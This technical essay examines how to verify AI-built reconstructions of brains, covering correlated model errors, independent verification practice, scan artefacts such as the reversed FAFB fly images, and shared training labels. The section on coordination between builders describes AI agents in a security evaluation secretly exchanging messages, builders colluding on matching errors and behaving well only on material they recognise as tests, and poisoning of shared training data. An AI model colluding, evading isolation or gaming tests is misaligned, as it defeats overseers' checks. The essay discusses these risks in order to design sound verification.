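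Three specialised networks trained only on mouse and fly scored 74 to 86% on merge errors in those species, but 58 to 67% in human tissue. The three adapted language models scored 68 to 77% on human tissue. *ConnectomeBench* (2025), an earlier test of language models, also found them weak on merge errors. If the AI builders of a human emulation had all trained mainly on animal tissue, they might all miss the same kind of error.

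The correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 among language models are therefore a warning, but not an estimate of how correlated builders' mistakes on tissue would be. Builders trained on different specimens might be less alike than language models are, but they might also be more alike, because they would all face the same blurred spots in the same images.

### What two builders can share

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things AI systems can have in common that make their errors coincide. The paper is about software security, where one family of models may write a program, defend it and test it. The table adapts the list to brain emulation and adds published methods. The last column is inference, since nobody has run a project like this.

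| What two builders share | How it makes their errors coincide | What separating it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, the general network that developers adapt to a task | Adapted versions keep its blind spots | Networks trained from scratch on different designs, with records of their ancestry |
| Training data | Both learn the same wrong labels and have the same gaps | Different specimens and different annotators |
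| Reward signal, the score that training tries to raise | Both learn to give the answers that one scorer prefers | Scorers that separate groups design from separate examples |
| Specification | Both follow the same mistaken instruction | Separate teams writing instructions from the same scientific goal |
| Tools | A bug in alignment software reaches both | A second implementation, or extra tests of the shared one |
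| Published methods | Both adopt an algorithm with the same weak point | Assigning each builder a different method |
| The AI that judges them | It accepts mistakes that it would make itself | A judge of different origin, and tests against recordings from the living brain |

A shared base model can be hard to detect from outside. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had publicly stated any connection. Company names don't reveal whether models share a base, so inspectors would need access to training records.

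The evidence on reward signals comes from an experiment by Begin and colleagues, who compared the same models before and after preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to produce the answers a scorer prefers. Correlation between copies of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. The experiment shows that such training makes one model's answers more uniform. Two developers who used the same scorer might plausibly converge as well, but the experiment did not test this.

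The specification is probably the hardest item to separate. An error in it passes every check that uses the same specification, as Ghanem notes. If all builders follow an instruction to treat synapse count as strength, their results will match even if that is wrong. But builders need some common definitions, such as what counts as a neuron or a connection, or nobody could compare their results.

A shared AI judge can score builders wrongly even if the builders differ from one another. Kim and colleagues used models' answers as the key for grading other models. Each judge scored models less accurate than itself too high, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and scored more accurate models too low, because it marked them wrong wherever they were right and it was mistaken. An AI judge could therefore rank the best builder of an emulation below a mediocre one.

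Ghanem proposes measuring the independence of a builder and its checker instead of inferring it from who made them. The measure is the share of the builder's errors that the checker misses, divided by the share of errors from an unrelated source that it misses. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the checker misses this builder's errors more often than those from the unrelated source.

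### Independent verification and validation

Large engineering projects often have a separate body check their software without writing a second version of it. This is called independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. For a brain emulation, verification would include checking that a reconstruction follows from the scan, and validation would include checking that the emulation behaves like the brain.

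The main standard is IEEE 1012. The edition published by IEEE (2012) defines independent verification and validation (IV&V) in an annex marked "informative", which means it is explanatory, not binding. A newer edition took effect in October 2025.

NASA set up its IV&V programme in 1993, on the recommendation of the National Research Council and the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, according to Hunt (2012), in *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation*. NASA's software assurance standard, which NASA's *IV&V Surveillance* reproduces, defines three kinds of independence:

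- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial independence means that they belong to a different organisation and decide for themselves what to examine, how and when. They can report their findings without the developer's approval.
- Financial independence means that the developer doesn't control their budget.

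The National Research Council's 1993 review of shuttle software, published as *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, adds that checkers should have their own tools. If they have to share the developer's tools, they should test those tools further so that a common tool does not hide errors. In the weakest arrangement the review describes, called embedded IV&V, the checkers work for the developer and report to the same managers. A company that used one copy of its model to check another copy's work would have something similar.

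Independence slows checking. The US Air Force told the review's committee that the further removed the checkers were from the developers, the longer their findings took to arrive. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) reports that the shuttle's checkers worked for a separate company but sat alongside the developers.

There is decent evidence that IV&V finds faults. Almost half of the potential problems that the shuttle's checkers logged were errors that did not endanger the current mission, and NASA scheduled them for correction in a later release. The Air Force told the committee that IV&V had found errors that others would have overlooked. NASA's *Economic Output, Education, and More* reports that 26 high-priority risks affecting 15 projects were resolved in the 2022 fiscal year.

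It is much less clear whether IV&V finds enough faults to justify its cost, because these figures lack a comparison with similar projects that went without it. One study, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, compared two flight-dynamics projects that used IV&V with two similar earlier ones that did not. It found no improvement in either the process or the product, though four projects are too few to settle the question. NASA once claimed that IV&V had produced $1.6 billion of value in a year, but *Rocket science and big money* traces that figure to multiplying $19 million of spending by an assumed return of 83 to 1.

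Checkers have always had far fewer people than developers, so they concentrate on the riskiest parts. The shuttle's checkers covered 15 software functions in 1988 and only six from 1992. AI checkers could cover much more of a brain emulation, but the three kinds of independence would not be enough. Ghanem points out that two organisations with separate staff, managers and budgets can license the same model, meet the standard, and still have the same blind spots. The National Research Council's rule about shared tools arguably already covers this, since the model would be their most important shared tool.

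### Coordination between builders

Builders could also produce matching errors on purpose, or agree to overlook each other's errors. The research organisation METR reported that in July 2026, AI agents that were supposedly isolated from one another in an OpenAI security evaluation exchanged messages. A claim that builders worked independently therefore needs evidence that they could not communicate, not just that they were told to work separately.

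Accidental errors tend to occur in difficult places, so their frequency on test material is a reasonable guide to their frequency elsewhere. Coordinated errors could appear anywhere, including where the images are clear, and coordinating builders could avoid making them on any material they recognised as a test. Using different models would not prevent coordination, because unrelated systems can also exchange messages.

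Low correlation between builders' errors is not evidence of honesty either. Begin and colleagues told some of their agents to bet against the truth. The malicious agents' errors correlated with each other at 0.34, compared with 0.70 among honest agents, so ten malicious agents counted as 2.5 independent forecasters and ten honest ones as 1.4. A project that chose its builders only for low correlation would have chosen the malicious agents.

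An outsider could also cause both builders to make the same errors, without their knowledge, by planting bad examples in data they both learn from. Ghanem cites research showing that people can do this to web-scale training data at modest cost. Isolating the builders from each other would not prevent this, so they need separate training data.

To rule out communication between builders, a project could run each one on separate hardware under a different operator, log everything that goes in or out, and lock each reconstruction before any builder sees another's. Checkers would have to wait until the reconstructions were locked to choose which locations to examine. Builders could also communicate during the investigation of disagreements if they take part and can see each other's answers. Even completely isolated copies of one model might reach the same false result because they reason alike.

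## The destructive scan that every builder shares

Even builders with separate training data, tools and operators would have to work from the same images, because mapping a brain's synapses destroys the brain, so no one can take a new set. The microscope used largely determines how much evidence survives for a later checker.

### What each method leaves behind

Every electron microscope method starts with fixing, staining and embedding the tissue, and mistakes at this stage are permanent. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) describe dissecting out a female fly's brain and nerve cord within five minutes and leaving them in fixative overnight. A human brain has more than ten million times the volume of a fly's, so fixative would take far longer to reach its centre, and cells there could deteriorate in the meantime.

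In serial sectioning, each slice from the diamond knife lands on a thin film. Zheng and colleagues put three slices of the FAFB fly brain on each metal grid, while Bates and colleagues collected 7,010 slices on a reel of tape. The microscope sends electrons through each slice, which stays on its film and can be imaged again. Zheng and colleagues re-imaged part of one slice at 0.5 nanometres per pixel instead of the original 4.

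The sections are fragile, though. Bates and colleagues lost ten completely, nine because the film ruptured before imaging and one because it landed in the wrong place on the tape. They got only partial images of another 30.

Ion-beam milling, which Berg and colleagues used for the male fly, destroys each layer before the microscope records the next one, so checkers have no tissue to re-examine. The method produces images about five times finer in depth than FAFB's, which makes thin branches easier to follow.

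Expansion microscopy swells tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses. The swollen tissue survives imaging, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have stained a single mouse specimen repeatedly to show more than 20 proteins. X-rays pass through an intact block, so technicians can still section it for electron microscopy afterwards. But high X-ray doses damage tissue, and the group that resolved individual synapses this way needed extreme cold and a radiation-resistant resin.

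### How scan errors reach every reconstruction

In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) labelled the cell types in the FlyWire reconstruction of FAFB and recorded the faults they found. Some neurons lack a whole axon or dendrite because a main branch suddenly stops, typically where many fibres cross the midline. Others look almost black inside, and the software finds synapses in them less reliably. The axons of one type of smell neuron are dark on the left side and normal on the right, which suggests that the preparation caused the darkness. Any other builder working from FAFB would encounter the same faults.

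Misalignment is easier to undo, because software aligns the images after the scan and a second builder can repeat that step. Bates and colleagues aligned their images with one program and then refined the result with neural networks, but they could proofread 5,075 neurons only roughly, often because images were misaligned or missing. If a project gave its builders only the finished volume, without the raw images, they would all share every remaining alignment error.

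The mathematics of common failures shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of questions about the wiring on which the images are misleading, so that even a builder who reads them perfectly gets the wrong answer. On every other question, let θ(x) be the chance that a builder fails, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and suppose that the builders work separately. Then:

P(all N builders fail) = s + (1 − s) × (average of θ(x)^N over the other questions)

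Adding builders shrinks the second term but has no effect on s. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the images mislead on 0.1% of questions and that each builder independently fails on 1% of the rest. One builder is wrong about 1.1% of the time, two are both wrong 0.11% of the time, and all three are wrong 0.1001% of the time. With two builders, the scan already causes about 91% of the errors they share, so a third builder would add almost nothing, and the money would be better spent on checking the scan.

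Gaps in the images are less dangerous than misleading images, because builders may fill a gap with different guesses. Comparing their reconstructions would then reveal the disagreement, although nobody could tell from the images which guess, if any, was right.

Gaps would still be a serious problem in a human brain because human axons can be very long. Bates and colleagues lost only 0.14% of their sections. But a 10-centimetre axon running straight through sections 45 nanometres thick would cross about 2.2 million of them, and about 3,200 of those would be missing at the same rate of loss. If a builder bridged each gap correctly 99.9% of the time, only about 4% of such axons would have every gap bridged correctly, and a second builder working from the same scan would face the same gaps.

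The 99.9% is invented, and an isolated gap may well be easier to trace across than that figure implies. Zheng and colleagues had three teams independently trace the same neuron in FAFB, through a stretch of brain with three consecutive sections missing in one place and single sections missing in four others. None of the teams made a mistake on the main branches, and they differed only in which fine twigs they missed. But tracing one neuron tells us little about rare errors, and an axon in a dense bundle has many more neighbours that a builder could confuse it with.

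### The fly brain with left and right reversed

The best-documented scan error in connectomics affected the whole of FAFB. The asymmetric body, a small structure in the fly brain, is about four times larger on the right than on the left in almost every fly, but in the FlyWire reconstruction it seemed to be larger on the left. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* records that three consortium members, A. Bates, P. Kandimalla and S. Noselli, reported the problem after looking at the types of neurons that connect to the structure.

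This had two possible explanations. The FAFB fly might have been one of the few flies with mirrored organs, a condition called situs inversus, or somebody might have reversed the images. Closer inspection of the images could not show which was correct, because a mirror image of fly tissue looks like ordinary fly tissue.

Schlegel and colleagues used the physical sections to confirm that left and right had been swapped when the electron microscope images were first acquired. They chose grids with especially obvious stains and preparation faults, then compared light microscope pictures of those grids with low-magnification views of the electron microscope images, using the blemishes as landmarks.

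The preprint *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes reveals principles of circuit stereotypy and variation* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2023) made the explanation public five years after Zheng and colleagues published the scan. By then, other researchers had used the images to build an aligned volume, an automatic segmentation, proofread neurons and many three-dimensional models. Schlegel and colleagues judged it impractical to correct the raw data, so they corrected the left and right labels instead and published software that mirrors the data for anyone who needs the usual orientation. The original images remain reversed, so in a frontal view the fly's left appears on the viewer's left, the opposite of the convention.

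Every reconstruction from those images had inherited the error, including tracings people made by hand before FlyWire. For example, earlier work had placed a set of touch-sensitive neurons from the head in the right hemisphere, but they are in the left. Any number of independent builders would have agreed on the wrong side, because the reversal isn't visible in any single image.

The flip did not change which neurons connect to which, but it would matter once somebody attached an emulation to a body. If they trusted the old labels, the virtual left eye would feed the neurons of the real fly's right eye, and commands meant for the right legs would reach the left ones. These two swaps would cancel out in most behaviour. The fly would still turn towards food, so two builders could both pass that test with a reversed fly. A person emulated this way would presumably notice when they tried to read,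 because the writing would look reversed.

If the team had milled FAFB with an ion beam, they would have had no grids to examine. The anatomy would still have looked suspicious, but it would have been harder to rule out that the fly was a rare mirrored one.

### What to keep from a human scan

FAFB's grids already had etched reference marks, barcodes and serial numbers, which Zheng and colleagues used to track them. These marks let a checker match each image to a physical section, but they helped with the flip only after somebody had a reason to look. A project scanning a human brain could routinely check for a flip by marking one side of the brain before removing it from the skull and confirming that the mark appears on the correct side of the images.

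Both fly teams also X-rayed the hardened block before cutting it. Bates and colleagues used their scan to look for obvious damage and later published the coordinates of known artefacts in their images. Builders could use such a list to report low confidence in those places instead of guessing.

Nobody has scanned a whole human brain this way, so the table is inferred from work on flies and mice.

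| Kept or recorded | What a later checker could test | What it would leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| MRI scan of the living person, with one side of the head marked | Left and right, overall shape, large missing pieces | Anything at the scale of single neurons |
| Recordings of brain activity in life | Whether the emulation predicts activity that nobody used to build it | Regions that nobody recorded |
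| X-ray scan of each block before cutting | Cracks, the order of blocks, the size of gaps | Most individual synapses |
| Marks and serial numbers on every section | Swapped, reversed or missing sections | Damage from before the cutting |
| Raw images and microscope logs | Stitching and alignment, or whether processing created an artefact | Details the microscope never captured |
| The sections themselves | Blurred places, by imaging them again | Torn or lost sections |
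| Tissue set aside before staining | The quality of preservation, and molecules that electron microscopes do not show | The wiring of the removed piece |

Any tissue that a project sets aside for checking is missing from the emulation. Samples would therefore have to be small, or come from places where the loss matters least, and those places may not be representative of the rest of the brain.

By Zanichelli and colleagues' method, the raw images of a mouse brain at 10 nanometres would fill about one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. Those of a human brain would fill around 2,000 exabytes, so a project would be tempted to compress the images heavily or delete them once a reconstruction looked finished. Compression software can already shrink electron microscope images by up to 128 times without harming the tracing of neurons. But compression might remove the faint cues that software uses to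 predict transmitters, and the loss could go unnoticed. A project could test for this by running all its builders on both the original and the compressed versions of a sample.

The most valuable records have to be made first, while the person is alive, because they are the only direct evidence of how the brain behaved. Even these would be sparse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and MRI cannot resolve individual neurons. After death, nobody can record the activity that was missed, restore a milled layer, or find out exactly what a cell looked like before it deteriorated.

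### When another specimen exists

Animal researchers can often make up for a bad scan by using another animal. *Comparative Connectomics Reveals How Partner Identity, Location, and Activity Specify Synaptic Connectivity* used electron microscope volumes from four fly larvae. A gap in one volume's sections prevented the complete reconstruction of three types of neuron, but the researchers also had a volume of another normal larva's whole central nervous system.

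Scanning a second animal does not help if the same step damages both. The fly that Bates and colleagues mapped is missing about 9,390 cells because it lacks the lamina, an outer layer of the visual system, and a small centre that serves the fly's simple eyes. The male fly dataset lacks the same two regions, although a different team produced it. FAFB includes them, so researchers can study those cells in a third fly.

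For an emulation of a particular person, another brain could only suggest what is typical. That might be enough to flag a possible error, as it was when FAFB's asymmetric body appeared on the wrong side. Correcting everything that looked unusual would be unsafe, because some oddities are real. In FAFB, a large bundle of visual neurons takes an abnormal route on the left side of the brain but still reaches its proper targets. Schlegel and colleagues found oddities of this kind in about 0.4% of central brain neurons.

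They could identify these partly by comparing each neuron with its counterpart on the other side of the same brain, or in the hemibrain. This works because most types of fly neuron reappear in similar form on both sides and in different animals. It is less clear how far that holds for vertebrates, and it is least likely to hold for the features that make one person's brain different from another's. To tell a real peculiarity from a scanning fault in those features, a checker would need the original tissue or a record made before the scan.

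## Errors inherited from shared training data in connectomics

Two reconstructions can also agree on a mistake because their software learned from the same examples. Networks that trace neurons learn from small, hand-labelled blocks of tissue, and several important products of the FAFB scan relied on networks trained on the same three blocks.

### How a network learns to trace neurons

Annotators make training data by marking which cell each voxel belongs to in a small block of electron microscope images. Developers run the network on the block and adjust its internal settings until its output matches the marks. They then run it on the rest of the brain, which is unmarked.

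For the fly brain, the most important blocks come from a public competition called CREMI. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* describes them as three cubes, each 5 micrometres on a side, with 1,965 labelled synapses. All three are from the FAFB fly's calyx, a region that receives information about smells. Together they cover about one part in 47,000 of the brain's 0.0175 cubic millimetres of neuropil, the tissue where neurons make synapses.

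FlyWire's network detects boundaries by estimating how likely neighbouring voxels are to belong to the same cell, and other software joins the voxels into larger and larger pieces. *Automated Reconstruction of a Serial-Section EM Drosophila Brain with Flood-Filling Networks* (Lindsey, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) instead segments FAFB with a flood-filling network, which grows one neuron at a time through a window about half a micrometre wide. Networks like these mostly repeat the kinds of local decision that the annotators made, including their conventions.

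How to count synapses is one such convention. A fly synapse usually has one sending site facing several receiving sites. Berg and colleagues detected 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites in the male fly, so a builder trained to count sending sites would report about a seventh as many synapses as one trained to count receiving sites. Neither would be wrong, but two builders trained on the same convention would agree on the number even if that convention was unsuitable for a simulation.

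Teams that share training data can also share omissions. Lindsey and colleagues kept their tracing network out of areas such as glia, partly because such textures were rare in the training blocks. This prevented some errors but left those areas untraced. Another team using the same blocks would have the same reason to exclude those areas.

### Which reconstructions share an ancestor

In *FlyWire*, Dorkenwald, McKellar and colleagues (2020) realigned the CREMI cubes, which contained misalignments, and trained their boundary detector on them. Lindsey and colleagues used the same cubes for their own segmentation of FAFB. They added about 2,000 cubic micrometres of labels, over five times the volume of the cubes, by correcting the output of an earlier segmentation. Any mistakes the correctors missed became part of the training data.

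FlyWire's synapses come from a separate program by Buhmann and colleagues, who trained it only on CREMI. FlyWire's neurons and synapses therefore both depend on labels from the calyx, although different teams wrote the software.

| Product | Scan | Software | Known links to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire segmentation | FAFB | Boundary-detecting network | CREMI labels |
| FlyWire synapses | FAFB | Detector by Buhmann and colleagues | CREMI labels |
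| Flood-filling segmentation of FAFB | FAFB | Flood-filling network | CREMI labels, plus corrections to an earlier segmentation |
| Hemibrain | A different female fly, ion beam | Flood-filling network | Network type and some developers in common with the male fly |
| Male fly nervous system | A male fly, ion beam | Flood-filling network, then automated proofreading | Network type and some developers in common with the hemibrain |
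| MICrONS | Mouse cortex, cut sections | Boundary-detecting network | Software and some developers in common with FlyWire |

The two segmentations of FAFB share both a scan and a set of labels, so they are not fully independent, even though different groups made them with different kinds of network. The hemibrain is a better check on FlyWire. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* describes the two projects' technology as distinct at every stage, apart from a shared image viewer. The hemibrain's ion-beam images also have cubic voxels, whereas FAFB's are ten times longer in depth than in width, so labels made for one kind of image must be converted before they suit the other.

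Using the same type of network can also lead two reconstructions to share errors, though less so than using the same training labels. Developers compare network designs on public benchmarks such as SNEMI3D, a small block of mouse cortex, and FIB-25, a block of fly optic lobe imaged with an ion beam. They tend to drop designs that score badly, so two builders may share a weakness that the benchmarks never tested, even if neither trained on the benchmarks' labels.

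The projects also share people. Philipp Schlegel, Marta Costa and Gregory Jefferis worked on both FlyWire and the male fly connectome. Experienced annotators probably make fewer mistakes, but they may carry the same habits from one brain to the next.

### Where the networks fail

A network's published accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy on tissue unlike its training data. Lindsey and colleagues compared their segmentation with 525 hand-traced neurons and found no merge errors in 491 of them. But all the neurons were Kenyon cells or olfactory projection neurons, and both types have branches in the calyx, where the training cubes came from. The team had also used a small block of the calyx to choose which saved versions of the network to keep. The score is therefore a much weaker guide to the network's accuracy in the rest of the brain.

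Lindsey and colleagues also left out one neuron with abnormally dark cytoplasm, which the network had repeatedly split, partly omitted and in a few places merged with others. Excluding it is reasonable for measuring typical performance, but dark neurons are a known fault of FAFB, and anyone building a human emulation would need to know how often their network fails on them.

Missing and shifted sections cause more widespread problems. Dorkenwald and colleagues found that automated reconstruction of the published version of FAFB failed mainly because of misalignments. They realigned the whole volume with neural networks, whereas Lindsey and colleagues realigned each small region just before tracing it. In a test block, the local method and a rule that stopped tracing at large shifts together cut merge errors about tenfold.

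Realignment could not repair damaged sections, so Lindsey and colleagues replaced many of them with a copy of the preceding section. This nearly tripled the average distance the network could trace without an error, but it created some new merge errors, which a later step offset. Where three consecutive sections were missing, they used another network to generate images for the gap. Such images may help a tracer cross a gap, but they contain no evidence about what was there. If a project gave its builders a volume already repaired this way, all of them would trace the same invented tissue.

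An expert working for Dorkenwald and colleagues checked 999 detections from the Buhmann synapse detection program and judged 615 true, 285 false and 99 ambiguous. FlyWire later removed duplicates, low-scoring detections and synapses with no neuron attached, which cut the total from 244 million to about 130 million, so the final error rate is presumably lower. Accuracy still varies by region, and *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports that the detector does worse on some cell types, particularly sensory neurons, because its training labels covered only a few regions.

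To guard against detection errors, FlyWire usually ignores connections with fewer than five synapses. This is partly justified by the assumption that the errors are independent, so a connection with many synapses should survive a few mistakes. In an invented example, if two neurons share eight synapses and the detector finds each with a probability of 80%, it will find at least five of them 94% of the time. If it finds only 40% of the synapses on a sensory neuron, because they look unlike the ones in the calyx, the connection will pass the threshold only 17% of the time. Builders using the same detector would tend to lose the same connections, so their reconstructions would agree in making sensory neurons look more weakly connected than they are.

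Shared training data can't explain every shared failure, though. Berg and colleagues, working with ion-beam images and a different kind of network, also failed to reconstruct some sensory and motor neurons because of segmentation problems. Such neurons may be hard for any method to reconstruct, which is the situation Eckhardt and Lee's model describes.

The FlyWire and male fly reconstructions both leave many thin twigs unattached to proofread neurons. In FlyWire, 93.7% of sending sites belong to a proofread neuron, but only 44.7% of receiving sites do, because most receiving sites lie on fine twigs. The male fly's figures are similar, at 94% and 42%. FlyWire's proofreaders concentrated on the thick main branches and usually added twigs only when they came across them. Raising FlyWire's 44.7% to 50% would require people to examine over 700,000 more fragments. The teams can count the loose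 twigs, unlike mistakes that look like finished neurons.

Tissue from another species is harder still. In tests by Li and colleagues, specialised networks trained on mouse and fly were much worse at spotting merge errors in human tissue. A builder might need many more human labels to close that gap. If every builder used the same few human blocks, their reconstructions would share a source of training data, as reconstructions of FAFB share CREMI.

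### Automated proofreading as a new common source

Human proofreading used to correct some inherited errors, since people could notice what a network had missed. That protection weakens as networks learn to proofread by training on earlier human corrections.

Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a network on 40,000 decisions by proofreaders of the male fly about whether to join two fragments. On 20,000 other decisions, it could find 90% of the correct joins, and about 90% of the joins it proposed were correct. The team then ran it on about a million loose fragments that nobody would have had time to examine, and accepted 200,000 joins without individual human review. This saved about four person-years and raised the share of connections with a proofread neuron at both ends by 1.3 percentage points.

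After people reviewed a random sample of 2,000 proposed joins, Huang and colleagues chose a cut-off with an expected error rate below 3%. At that rate, up to 6,000 of the accepted joins would be wrong. The estimate depends on one proofreader's judgements, and the two reviewers did not always agree.

The training examples have a subtler bias, because proofreaders mostly saw pairs of fragments that the flood-filling network had given intermediate scores. The network joined high-scoring pairs automatically, and proofreaders rarely saw low-scoring ones. Autoproof therefore learned little about places where the network gave a high score to a wrong join or a low score to a correct one. Autoproof also does not split neurons, so any merge error that the network made and people missed will remain.

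Huang and colleagues want to find out whether corrections from one brain can guide the proofreading of another. If they can, new connectomes will be much cheaper, but they will inherit the habits of the male fly's proofreaders. Two builders with different segmentation networks could end up using the same corrector. The language models that Li and colleagues adapted in 2026 raise the same issue, because they too learned from experts' earlier corrections.

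A project could reduce shared errors by using a different kind of corrector for each builder. NEURD, for example, corrects merge errors using features that people designed from their knowledge of neurons. Huang and colleagues consider it complementary to their own method, which learns from annotations. Hand-designed features could also cause errors, but probably in different places. Projects should also keep automatically accepted joins out of later training sets, or a network could learn to repeat its own mistakes.

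### A test with disjoint training volumes

The effect of shared labels would be fairly simple to measure. Two teams with no annotators in common would each annotate a separate block of tissue, without seeing each other's work. Developers would train one builder on each block, and a third team would annotate another block to score them both. Scoring should use the same fixed list of questions about the tissue for both builders, such as whether two marked points belong to the same neuron.

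If builder A is wrong on a fraction p_A of the questions, builder B on p_B, and both on p_AB, the quantity of interest is:

R = p_AB / (p_A × p_B)

R is 1 if the errors are independent, and higher if the builders tend to fail in the same places. A high value alone would not show that the labels caused the overlap, because some places are hard for every builder. The developers would therefore also need to train two builders on the same block, with the same network designs and amount of training data as the disjoint pair.

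Suppose, with invented numbers, that every builder is wrong on 200 of 10,000 questions. If their errors were independent, two builders would both be wrong on about four. If the pair with shared labels is both wrong on 120 questions and the pair with separate labels on 70, then separating the labels removed 50 of the 116 excess joint errors. The other 66 would come from things the builders still share, such as the network design, the imaging method and the difficulty of the tissue. Repeating the test with different network designs would show how many of those 66 the design explains.

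The third block has to be large, or contain many difficult places, because two independent builders will both be wrong on only about one question in a million if each is wrong on one in a thousand. Split errors, merge errors, dark neurons, gaps and twigs each need a separate score, because an average could hide a complete overlap in one of them. Somebody would also have to recheck the joint failures with better images, since a mistake in the third team's answers would look like an error that both builders share.

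Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest is a step in which Lindsey and colleagues combined five segmentations made by three saved versions of one network, keeping pieces apart if any of the five separated them. They chose two of the versions because those avoided merge errors that the others made in a small test area. So even networks with the same training data can make somewhat different mistakes, but the step was meant to remove errors, not to measure how often the versions failed together.

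Part of the test could use existing data. Both automatic segmentations of FAFB are available, and *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* notes that 27 laboratories have taken part in a shared system for tracing neurons by hand. Someone could count the places where both segmentations disagree with those tracings, ideally far from the calyx. This would show how alike two different networks are when both are trained on CREMI, but isolating the labels' effect would require retraining at least one network on new blocks.

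Even separate blocks could contain the same mistake if all three teams followed the same annotation guide. If the guide told them to ignore faint contacts, both builders would learn to ignore them, and the third team would mark both reconstructions as correct. To prevent this, at least one team would have to write its own guide from the biology, and the project would then need to distinguish disagreements about definitions from tracing errors.

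## How well independently made fruit fly connectomes agree

Fly researchers have already compared connectomes that different groups made by different methods. The best-studied pair is FlyWire and the hemibrain, which share almost no technology. Much of their wiring matches, but the maps come from two different flies, so each disagreement reflects either an error in one map or a real difference between the flies.

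### Matching neurons in two flies

To compare the wiring of two brains, researchers must first work out which neurons correspond. Schlegel and colleagues did this in three stages.

The comparison began with registration, which means warping one brain to match the shape of the other. Software moved the hemibrain's neurons into FlyWire's coordinates, stretching some regions more than others, so that people could view both sets together.

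Next they compared shapes with the program NBLAST, which treats a neuron as a cloud of points, each with a direction. For each point, it finds the nearest point on the other neuron and scores how close the two are and how well their directions match. The team scored each neuron in a pair against the other and kept the lower score, because a short fragment can closely match part of a large neuron with a very different overall shape. From a manual check of 237 hemibrain neurons, they estimated that 99% have a very similar neuron in FlyWire.

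Some neurons look too alike to tell apart by shape, so the last stage used their connections. A cell type is a group of neurons with similar shape and connections. For each neuron, the team counted its synapses with every cell type already matched in both brains, then grouped neurons whose counts had similar proportions. This stage depends entirely on the earlier matches, so a mistake in those could lead to others.

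### Which cell types and connections recurred

The team that built the hemibrain proposed 5,235 cell types based on the shapes of its neurons. Schlegel and colleagues tested whether each type also appeared in FlyWire, which maps another fly. They found 56% of the types unambiguously and another 13% after merging or splitting types, but could not find the remaining 32%.

This can happen even though 99% of neurons have a lookalike, because similar neurons often form a series in which A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C are clearly different. The hemibrain's annotators drew boundaries within such series using one side of one brain, and split groups when in doubt. The hemibrain also cuts off many neurons at its edges, but this probably explains only a minority of the failures. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how to classify neurons, and better tracing would not have prevented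 it.

The team responded by defining a cell type more strictly, as a group of neurons that are each more similar to neurons in another brain than to any other neuron in their own. This makes types more dependable, but it also guarantees some agreement in any later comparison that uses them, because similarity between brains is part of the definition.

After matching the cell types, the team could compare edges. An edge here means all the synapses from one type to another, so it can involve many neurons.

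| Measure | Left and right sides of FlyWire | Hemibrain and FlyWire |
|---|---|---|
| Edges on one side or in one brain that recur in the other | 59–61% | 53% |
| Correlation of edge weights | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Cell types with a different number of neurons | About 1 in 6 | About 1 in 3 |
| Average weight of the counterpart of a 30-synapse edge | 31 | 29 |
| Weakest quarter of those counterparts | 21 synapses or fewer | Fewer than 13 synapses |
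| Weakest 5% of those counterparts | 1–8 synapses | 1–2 synapses |

The correlation of 0.80 mostly reflects a few very strong edges. Most edges are weak and have little effect on this kind of correlation, so it can be high even when they vary a lot, as the last two rows show they do.

An edge's synapse count is the best guide to whether it will recur. An edge with one synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing on a given side of FlyWire and a 16% chance of appearing on both. Edges with more than ten synapses recurred over 90% of the time. They make up 16% of edges but contain about 79% of synapses. Even edges with many synapses sometimes fail to recur. The descending neuron DNp42, for example, receives 34 synapses from one cell type on the right side of FlyWire, but none on the left or in the hemibrain.

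The two projects share so little technology that they are unlikely to have produced the same false strong edge. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that strong edges between cell types are real. The comparison is much less informative about weak edges. A weak edge that appears in only one map may be a false detection in that map, a missed synapse in the other, or a difference between the flies.

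These figures also describe the best-matched part of the brain. Neurons with validated cell types account for 46.5% of the edges in FlyWire's central brain. The comparison left out types with imaging artefacts, many visual neurons that the hemibrain truncates, and the Kenyon cells, which flies need to store memories.

Kenyon cells show how hard it can be to separate biological differences between connectomes from technical ones. FlyWire has 2,597 on the right and 2,580 on the left, while the hemibrain has 1,917 on the one side it covers. By these counts FlyWire has about 35% more, though Schlegel and colleagues put the figure at 30%. A counting error is unlikely because FlyWire's two sides agree so closely, and a shortage of protein in the larva can produce extra cells of the type whose numbers differ most. The available inputs also seem to be divided among more cells in FlyWire, since each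 cell samples fewer kinds of smell signal.

But the hemibrain has more than twice as many receiving sites in the region where Kenyon cell axons run. The team attributes this to the synapse detectors, which seem to differ in how often they mark an unusual kind of contact between Kenyon cells. So one difference in these cells probably comes from the flies and another from the software, and each explanation needed a separate argument.

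### The technical noise model

Technical noise means differences between connectomes that come from imaging and reconstruction. A major source is incomplete proofreading, which researchers measure by the completion rate, the share of sending or receiving sites that belong to a proofread neuron. Berg and colleagues found that multiplying the sending and receiving rates gives roughly the share of connections with a proofread neuron at both ends, about 40% in the male fly.

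Incomplete proofreading alone can make weak edges appear in one map but not another. If each synapse independently had a 40% chance of having a proofread neuron at both ends, an edge with five real synapses would appear in 92% of maps, but an edge with one would appear in only 40%. Two maps of identical wiring could then differ on most of the single-synapse edges that appear in either.

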